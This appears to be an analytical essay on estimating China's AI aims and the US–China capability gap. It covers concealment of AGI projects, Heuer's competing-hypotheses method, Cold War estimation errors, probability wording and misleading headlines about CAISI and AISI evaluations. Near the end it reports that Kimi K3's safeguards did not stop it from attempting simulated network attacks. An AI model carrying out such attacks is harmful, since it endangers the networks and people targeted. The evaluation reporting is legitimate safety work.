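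A tender is only the start of a purchase. Companies have to bid, one has to win and deliver, the product has to pass tests, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well any of the systems worked or whether the military adopted them. Award notices would show that a project went ahead, and repeated orders from different units would suggest that the product worked.

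American officials describe a similar purpose. In assessments cited by Probasco and colleagues, the Pentagon says China's "core operational concept" is to use AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems, such as sensors and command networks. The Pentagon also expects China to use cyber attacks to disrupt an opponent's command and logistics. These are wartime uses of fairly specialised AI, and a military could want them without being interested in AGI.

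Chinese sources are less confident about the military's readiness. Its leaders doubt their own officers' judgement, which is one reason they want machines to help with decisions. Chinese scholars often write about how hard it is to keep networks secure in peace or war. The two problems make each other worse, because software that makes up for a weak officer needs data from a network that the enemy will attack first. State defence companies have also struggled to develop the technology, which helps explain why the military advertises to commercial suppliers. But many tenders exclude companies that have operated for less than three years.

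### Could a secret AGI project stay hidden?

A serious AGI project would probably not appear in public tenders, but it would still need electricity, chips, buildings and people. Analysts have looked for some of these more carefully than for others.

| Trace | Who has looked | What finding nothing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cooling and construction | Epoch AI, in satellite images | A good deal about giant sites, little about ordinary ones |
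| Chips | ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, in accounts, court cases and customs data | Little, because the estimates have wide margins |
| Missing researchers | CSET, in part, when it traced institutes and recruitment in Wuhan | Little, without a systematic count |

Whether China could hide an AI project depends on the project's size. According to Epoch, SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the computing power of nearly 1.2 million H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that many H100s would need about 1.6 gigawatts. A Chinese equivalent would use almost two-thirds of the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China. Other companies would notice the shortage, and the power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space.

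A smaller project could still be useful. The 50,000 GB300 chips that DeepSeek's founder thought necessary to match the largest American models in size would need roughly 175 megawatts by the same rule, and would make up about 7% of the computing power in China. The uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is several times larger than that. The state could take over part of a commercial data centre instead of constructing a secret building, and the site would look the same as before in satellite images.

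Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts by giving a secret project a 10% chance of existing. If searches would find a giant site 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9)). If searches would find a project inside an ordinary data centre only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8%.

Researchers may be harder to hide than chips. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly suspected a bomb project. Analysts could similarly look for Chinese AI specialists who disappear from papers, conferences and company websites at about the same time. This has become harder since Chinese academic databases closed to foreigners, and companies that stop publishing for commercial reasons would cause false alarms. An innocent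 explanation would be less likely if the missing specialists came from several rival companies.

Public statements by American intelligence agencies do not settle the matter either, because the agencies might not disclose a secret project they had found, to protect their sources. The public evidence makes a secret Chinese project on the scale of the largest American data centre unlikely, but it cannot exclude one that uses a few per cent of China's chips.

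## Comparing the views against all the evidence

The Five-Year Plan, the AI Plus targets and the absence of a giant data centre each fit more than one view of what China's leaders want. An analyst who considers them one at a time can interpret each as support for a favourite view and grow more confident each time. Intelligence agencies train their staff to compare all the views at once, and psychologists have tested whether the training helps.

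### Heuer's eight steps

The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, wanted to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that looked good enough. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps:

1. List the reasonable hypotheses, with help from colleagues who think differently. Keep a hypothesis that merely lacks evidence until something counts against it.
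2. List the evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything that ought to have appeared but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work along each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Work down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
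6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to separate the hypotheses. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Similarly, much of the evidence about Beijing's interest in AI shows that the interest exists but does little to separate the views.

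Step 5 ignores supporting evidence because people can find some for almost any hypothesis. This can favor a hypothesis with little support. Suppose four items strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has one item weakly for it, one weakly against it and three that are irrelevant. B wins because the evidence against it is weaker. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, mention another objection, that the method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was at the start.

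### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory deals with both objections. For each cell of the matrix, the analyst asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, a refinement that Heuer also suggested. Dividing one hypothesis's answer by another's gives the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₂)

If H₁ and H₂ start out equally probable and the evidence is three times as probable under H₁, the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of H₁, which is a probability of 75%. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged. With more than two hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each one's starting probability by all the figures in its column, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Multiplying is valid only if the items of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis.

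### Does Heuer's method improve judgement?

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested Heuer's method on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a person from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common 12 traits were in each tribe and which traits the person had, then estimated the chance that the person belonged to each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had just trained in the method and had to use it. The others worked however they liked.

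The average error was 26 percentage points with the method and 21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have been wrong by 33 points. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% with the method and 154% without it. The method made analysts much better at judging which traits were informative, but this did not lead to better estimates. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use the method.

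Simple arithmetic helped more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, so answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% each fell by five points. That cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Some of the gain was mechanical, since averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But larger groups ranked the tribes better only when the figures came from real analysts.

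Later trials have been no kinder to the method:

- Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared it with a procedure that took people through the probability calculation step by step. Neither improved accuracy, while adjusting and averaging the answers did.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer and more realistic material, such as tips from informants of varying reliability. People who used Heuer's method were no more consistent than the rest.
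- Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with knowledge of witness assessment to act as experts for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. The defence's experts put more weight on evidence that undermined the witness, and the method did not significantly reduce this bias.

Otzipka and Volbert also list some favourable findings, including a study in which the method reduced laypeople's tendency to look for confirmation. Many of the studies were small.

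Short training in probability has a better record. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) tested 43 analysts before and after a brief lesson. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6% to 11% in four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies.

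An analyst of China lacks much of the information that these experiments supplied. For example, nobody can look up what share of governments secretly pursue AGI. A matrix is still worth drawing because it shows colleagues exactly where they disagree, but drawing one doesn't make the conclusion more likely to be right. A better way to improve accuracy is to have several people fill in the matrix separately, then adjust their totals and average the results.

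### A worked example

This comparison assumes that China's leadership is leading a centralized push for AGI, exploring AGI within a policy that puts diffusion first, or indifferent to AGI. The table gives the probability of seeing each of four pieces of evidence under each hypothesis. All the figures are illustrative, and the three hypotheses start with equal probabilities.

| Evidence | Central drive | Exploration | Indifference |
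|---|---|---|---|
| Five-Year Plan: "explore" AGI, no deadline | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| AI Plus adoption targets | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No known central cluster | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Qiushi* warning about human survival | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0112 | 0.0972 | 0.0122 |
| Resulting probability | 9% | 81% | 10% |

The plan's wording is the evidence that best distinguishes between the hypotheses. It is three times as probable under exploration as under a central drive, because leaders who had ordered a drive would probably have set a deadline. It is also four times as probable under exploration as under indifference. The missing cluster is 2.25 times as probable under either exploration or indifference as under a central drive, so it counts against a drive but can't separate the other two. The AI Plus targets fit every hypothesis almost equally well, so Heuer would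 delete them.

The *Qiushi* warning was unlikely under all three hypotheses, but only its relative likelihood under each matters. It is modest evidence against indifference, but it doesn't help distinguish a drive from exploration, since either kind of leadership might let a Party journal print it.

Heuer's own scoring gives the same order. Two pieces of evidence count against a central drive (the wording and the cluster), two against indifference (the wording and the warning), and none against exploration.

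The next step is to change the doubtful figures:

- If 通用人工智能 in the plan means only general-purpose AI, indifferent leaders could easily have approved the wording. Raising 0.15 to 0.50 lifts indifference from 10% to 27%.
- If a shortage of chips or good concealment would hide any drive, 0.40 should be nearer 0.80. That lifts a central drive from 9% to 17%.
- Someone who starts out 60% sure of a central drive, with 30% on exploration and 10% on indifference, ends at 18%, 79% and 3%.

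Part of the exploration hypothesis's 81% also comes from its vagueness. It is compatible with a mild phrase in the plan, a strong one or none at all, so it should assign each of these a lower probability than a precise hypothesis would assign to its one prediction. Halving its 0.60 reduces exploration from 81% to 68%, which is still the highest of the three.

### Common errors

Counting one source several times makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose three newspapers report that Beijing has ordered an AGI programme, and each report is three times as probable if the order exists as if it doesn't. If the newspapers have separate sources, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises a 50% probability to 96%. If all three rely on the same official, the ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 75%. Much of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on one informant,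 code-named Curveball, who had made up claims about biological weapons. The three extracts from the *Qiushi* article are a milder case of the same problem.

Heuer's matrix does not prevent double-counting, because each report gets its own row. Karvetski and colleagues found that people using the matrix scored two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and that the error got worse when the overlap was more obvious.

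The failure to find a central cluster is evidence against a central drive only to the extent that somebody would have found the cluster if it existed. In the worked example, the probability of finding no cluster if there is a central drive is 0.40. An analyst who entered zero instead would rule out a drive, and no later evidence could change that, because zero times anything is zero.

Mirror-imaging is intelligence analysts' term for assuming that the other side thinks as we do. Anyone who expects a Chinese AGI drive to need one huge cluster is assuming that Beijing would copy the American approach. If Beijing is backing several routes to AGI at once, as CSET's researchers think, the lack of such a cluster is weaker evidence against a drive.

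**Explaining contrary evidence as deception.** Heuer warns against dismissing deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves none. But analysts should not use deception to explain away every contrary result. Suppose an official statement about AGI is either boastful or cautious, and the probability of a boast is 0.6 if there is a secret drive and 0.3 if there isn't. A boast then doubles the odds of a drive. The probabilities of a cautious statement are 0.4 and 0.7, so hearing one must cut the odds by almost half. An analyst who takes boasts as sincere and caution as a disguise wrongly counts both as evidence of a drive. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could have faked each item of evidence. Analysts should ideally do this before deciding which hypothesis the item favours.

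### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In response to the launches, they brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid build-up. Garthoff calls this a "somewhat panicked reaction" in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

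| Date of estimate | Soviet missiles forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961 (Air Force) | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

The agencies were wrong but confident. In the February 1960 estimate, published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they disagreed about where between 140 and 200 the number would fall, but all thought it was unlikely to exceed 200.

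The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a draft briefing from February 1961 by Sherman Kent, who ran the agency's estimates office. Kent explained that the evidence on testing was solid, because the United States detected almost every successful launch. The evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and Kent would have preferred to give no numbers at all. But military planners needed numbers, so the estimators assumed that Moscow, which could build missiles and had every reason to want them, would build them quickly and steadily. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to field only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better type.

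The estimators reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. That was sound, since they could not watch most of the country and would have seen little whether or not anything had been deployed. Their mistake was to assume a large number without firm evidence. They also considered it safer to assume the worst.

A long pause in Soviet tests of the missile in 1958 and 1959 was a clue that could have helped. The Air Force thought it meant that the missile had no problems left and was already going into service, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected unsolved problems. The Air Force was wrong, and so much depended on this one clue that it deserved the recheck in Heuer's sixth step. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty, and another in late 1961 settled the matter, according to Day in *Of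 myths and missiles*.

Kent's distinction applies well to Chinese AI. Outsiders can test a downloaded model even more thoroughly than American engineers could study a Soviet missile, but they have only fragments of evidence about chips and unreleased models. It is still unsafe to infer a vast programme from an impressive test.

The parallel fails for deployment. The Soviet Union had to build every missile and launcher separately, and analysts could count them in photographs. A developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so having few copies running today doesn't mean there will be few next month. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are doing. Another difference is that analysts in the 1950s overestimated Soviet missiles, whereas many observers before R1 underestimated Chinese AI.

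### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. A board that advised the president on intelligence proposed giving outsiders the same evidence the CIA had. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, the outsiders who studied Soviet aims, became known as Team B. They concluded that the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence, and that Moscow was seeking superiority.

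Team B described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and expected rapid military expansion. It thought the Soviets might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but still suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's later judgment that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms of the CIA proved wrong.

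The Soviet build-up was real, but Team B misjudged the reason for it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes a study of Soviet records by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig. Podvig found that the main cause was the inertia of the arms industry, which nobody in the Soviet system could restrain. He adds that the Soviet Union did seek advantage, or at least parity.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of its report and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepted that outside review was legitimate and that Team B made some valid technical points, but objected that the team on Soviet objectives represented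 only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. Pipes and colleagues admitted that they had too little time and that their report had flaws.

A second team is useful only if its members could have reached a different conclusion. A review of Beijing's AI aims should therefore include people who agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke as well as people who agree with Johnson.

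Podvig's finding also points to a gap in the worked example, where the leadership has a single aim under every hypothesis. A fourth column should cover the possibility that no one is directing the effort, and that provinces, institutes and companies promote AI for their own reasons. That would explain the AGI contests in Anhui and why founders make their declarations at about the time they raise money. The Soviet comparison is also limited, because Soviet arms factories belonged to the state, while many leading Chinese AI developers depend on customers and private investors who can stop paying.

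Garthoff also criticizes Cold War estimates for treating Soviet intentions as fixed when American actions helped to shape them. This mistake may matter more for software, because a government can redirect chips and researchers faster than it can design a bomber. Leaders who are only exploring AGI in 2026 might order a push for it in 2027 if they came to believe the United States was about to succeed.

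### The record on Chinese AI

Before R1, prominent people in the industry thought China was further behind than later measurements suggest. In April 2024, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Chinese developers were possibly two years behind. In May, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. Epoch AI later put the gap that May at 14 months.

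DeepSeek released R1 the following January, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest and 49.2% on a software test, compared with 79.2% and 48.9% for o1. The figures are DeepSeek's own, but such a result would have been very unlikely with a two-year lag.

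The estimates made before Kimi K3 were much better. Axios reported that American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in a lead of 6 to 12 months, and suggested that this lead had collapsed with K3. On Epoch's index, K3 was about five months behind, only a month less than the low end of that range. Axios also noted that new American models might restore some of the lead, and by December they had. The old estimate therefore looks better than the July reaction to K3.

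Forecasters have also overestimated Chinese developers. State of AI predicted in its 2025 report that a Chinese developer would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and planned to grade the prediction in October 2026. Only first place on a broad ranking would fulfill the prediction, so K3's win in front-end coding would not count. K3 reached only third place on Artificial Analysis's index.

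The Skeptic, one of two voices in ChinaTalk's debate of early 2025, pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors and might be worth $1 billion to $10 billion. By July 2026 investors valued DeepSeek at about $48 billion, so the Skeptic's evidence about money is now weaker. The Skeptic's view of the government has held up better, since there has been no public sign of the radical centralisation that ChinaTalk said would change its conclusion.

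Prediction markets offer a more continuous record of expectations. The betting site Polymarket has run contracts on which company will have the top-rated model at the end of a given month. Like Justin Lin's forecast, these contracts concern only first place, so a low price for Chinese companies does not mean they are far behind. Markets are also not necessarily more accurate than analysts. American intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market, and Mandel (2019) was sceptical of the claim that it had outperformed traditional analysis.

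No single outcome will show whether Lin was right to give a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Lin would score 0.04 if American companies still lead and 0.64 if a Chinese company does, while someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. One score mostly reflects luck, so judging forecasters of Chinese AI would take dozens of predictions from each of them, with dates and probabilities, and most public claims about the gap include neither.

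## How to communicate uncertainty about Chinese AI

If analysts write that Chinese AI developers are "likely" to stay behind, one reader may take that to mean a 55% chance and another a 90% chance. American intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and psychologists have tested some of their solutions.

### Words for probability

Sherman Kent, the CIA official who distrusted the numbers in the missile-gap estimates, made the best-known early attempt to communicate uncertainty clearly. His *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer reporting on aerial photographs. The officer says that they show a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that its owners will probably improve it sooner or later. The officer can see the runway in the photographs, infers the military purpose from good evidence such as the aircraft parked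 there, and predicts an improvement that the owners may not have decided on yet.

Some claims about Chinese AI are easier to verify than others. Testers can observe a model's score, but they have to infer how many chips its developer owns. Nobody can know whether Beijing will order a push for AGI in 2028 if its leaders haven't decided.

Kent became interested in the wording after a misunderstanding. In March 1951, American agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65%, and the official was startled, having assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

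Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. They started with 11 levels but cut them to five after deciding that their evidence didn't justify such precision. The agencies never formally adopted the table, and Kent recalls that a good many people laughed. Half a century later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, imposed a similar scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, has seven bands, with two sets of terms for them.

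| Term | Alternative | Probability | Kent's nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Probably not (20–40%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Probable (63–87%) |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | None |
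| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain (87–99%) |

The two scales differ in places. An 85% chance was "probable" for Kent and is "very likely" under the directive, so writers who use these words have to say which scale they come from.

"Possible" is not on the directive's scale. Kent wanted analysts to use it only when they could give no odds, and never with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". "It is possible that China has a secret AGI project" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%, so it gives readers almost nothing to act on.

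### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely something is, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. Someone about to toss a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, because more research would not change the figure. An analyst who knows nothing about a ministry's plans might also give a 50% chance that it will fund a large computing cluster, but should have low confidence in that estimate, because one leaked document could move it to 5% or 95%.

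ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that China is unlikely to take the lead" could leave a reader unsure whether "high" describes the evidence or the odds. Two sentences avoid the problem: "China is unlikely (20–45%) to take the lead by 2030. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it depends on export rules that may change."

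The rule has not ended the confusion. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper reviewed the history and found that agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but only some considered how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons had also used confidence levels without explaining them.

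Probability and confidence also depend partly on the same evidence. NIU gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in this judgement. That makes no sense, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty. NIU asked whether the agencies should define confidence levels better, replace them or leave them alone. Until they decide, the reason for a confidence level is more useful to a reader than the level.

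Two of ODNI's other rules resemble Heuer's steps. Analysts must say what would follow if their main assumptions were wrong, and what new evidence would change their conclusion. They must also explain how a judgement differs from their previous one. Journalists seldom explain this when they report a new estimate of China's lag, although a change of tests can shorten the estimated lag as easily as a better Chinese model can.

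### What readers understand

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's terms on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four formats.

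| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up showing the band | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the band in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the pop-up helped little, largely because fewer than half of the people offered them ever used them. Most readers probably won't look at a table of definitions at the back of a report either.

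The overlap figures understate how well readers understood the terms. The researchers divided the overlap between two ranges by the total span the ranges cover. Someone who thinks "likely" means 60–70% therefore scores only 40% (10 ÷ 25), even though that range is entirely inside the official band of 55–80%. The share of best estimates inside the band avoids this problem, and brackets still did much better than words alone on that measure. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people and a NATO scale, in which numerical ranges also did better than words alone, whether the ranges appeared with words or by themselves.

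Readers disagreed more about what "unlikely" means than about what "likely" means. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". So "Chinese developers are likely (55–80%) to remain behind" should be clearer than "Chinese developers are unlikely (20–45%) to catch up", though the two statements mean the same thing.

Specialists disagree about these words too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them considered an avalanche "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would produce one. Some may have thought that even a 10% chance was high for something so dangerous. Writers on AI risk could easily do the same without noticing, and call a small chance of a frightening event "likely".

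### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many writers leave out error margins because they expect the margins to reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop for the range could have been due to chance.

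Across four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. On the BBC site, readers thought an unemployment rate of 3.9% was less certain when the article added "between 3.7% and 4.1%", but they trusted it no less.

In the third experiment, a range reduced trust when it appeared without a best estimate but not when it appeared with one. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers think the number was any less certain. The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they responded to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

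These experiments were about current facts rather than forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths made people trust scientists less than a single number did. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that in several older studies 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of the opposite. An estimate of how far behind Chinese models are now resembles the unemployment figures, but a forecast of when they will catch up is closer to the COVID-19 case, so forecasters should expect to lose more trust by being open about their uncertainty.

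### The case against numbers

The most common objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. A 35% chance that Beijing will launch an AGI programme looks like the result of a calculation, even if an analyst chose it after a few hours of reading. Kent called the opponents of numbers "poets". One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". These opponents also thought many readers would take away only a general impression, however carefully the author chose the terms.

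Vague words don't stop readers from thinking of a number. Kent's colleagues each had a number in mind for "serious possibility", and the phrase only hid their disagreement. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its words from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would mistake the figures for scientific measurements. They got used to the practice, and it drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

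Precise forecasts can also contain information that is lost when they are rounded. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into broader bands, including those that intelligence agencies use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Under the Brier score, forecasting q for an event whose true probability is p adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the chance at 22% but writes only "unlikely", and the reader assumes the middle of the band, 32.5%. The vague wording adds a penalty of 0.105², or about 0.011. That is small for one forecast, but a reader who relies on hundreds of them will make worse decisions than necessary.

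The tournament result doesn't settle how precise estimates about China should be, because the tournament's questions had clear answers and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody will ever announce whether the Politburo "really wanted" AGI in 2026, so an analyst who puts the chance at 37% rather than 40% can't find out whether the difference meant anything. For questions like that, a rounded number with a wide range is the most anyone can defend. Forecasts about model releases or published budgets can be more exact.

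### How "about 8 months" became "falling behind"

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was "about 8 months" behind the American frontier. The Decoder's headline, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, attributed a different claim to the same evaluation. "Falling behind" suggests that the gap is growing, whereas CAISI's figure gives only its size.

CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a fairly steady lag, and nowhere wrote that the gap was growing. The Decoder may have taken that idea from CAISI's chart, which has a separate trend line for each country. Its article was more careful than its headline. It gave the eight-month figure, listed the subjects tested, suggested that CAISI had a political agenda, and pointed out that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap. A Hacker News thread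 then combined the eight-month figure and the growing gap in its title: "Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind".

The headline also omitted the domains, so readers couldn't tell that V4 was near parity in mathematics. It omitted the date, April 2026, which matters because CAISI's next evaluation, in June, put the lag at six months. And it presented a comparison of publicly released models as a claim about two countries.

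CAISI gave no error bars for the eight-month lag, only a margin of 28 points on V4's overall score, so the uncertainty was easy to leave out. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5, which V4 roughly matched, and GPT-5.5. At that rate, about 54 points a month, 28 points equal only about two weeks. But "eight months, give or take two weeks" would be falsely precise, because the margin covers only the statistical error in V4's score, and a different choice of tests could move the lag by months.

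### Lutnick and Kimi K3

When the British and American institutes published their preliminary cyber assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, posted that it "shows that Kimi K3 remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He also attributed the US lead to having the world's greatest innovators, but the testers had not studied the reasons for the lead.

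K3 was probably behind overall, as Epoch AI's broader index later suggested, but the assessment could not show that. Two days earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) had ranked the model second in the world on a private test of office work. K3 scored 1543, just behind Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons. K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, so even this result should be reported with the time and cost.

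The newspaper headline *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) names the domain in which K3 lags. The article reports that K3 scored 32.2% on the main test, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The test had only 41 tasks, so K3's score has a margin of about 14 points either way if each task is treated as a simple pass or fail. Even 46% would be far below 76%, so this margin doesn't change the ranking on this test.

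UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 may still be able to do it despite having no successes in 41 attempts, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

Lutnick's post left out the result that matters most to a company's security staff, which is that K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a corporate network in one of its ten attempts. The best American models did so in six or seven of ten, but the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The post also left out the word "preliminary", the wide error bars and the date, a week after K3's release. The testers compared K3 with American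 models that had public versions, so they could not say how it compared with unreleased models.

Others, like Lutnick, used K3 to support familiar arguments. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collects reactions from the day after the model's release. President Trump's adviser David Sacks cited K3 to warn against American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned $1 trillion of American spending on AI. Any of them could be right, but readers should know what each was already arguing for.

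### Headlines that made the gap look smaller

Simplification can also make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than the evidence supports. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AISI, warned readers not to extend its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag beyond cyber skills. The headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) left out the word "cyber", although the first sentence included it. The headline of The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* mentioned cyber but reduced the range to "just four months".

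The Decoder made China look further behind in May and closer this time, which suggests the usual pressure for a short, striking headline more than a bias for or against China.

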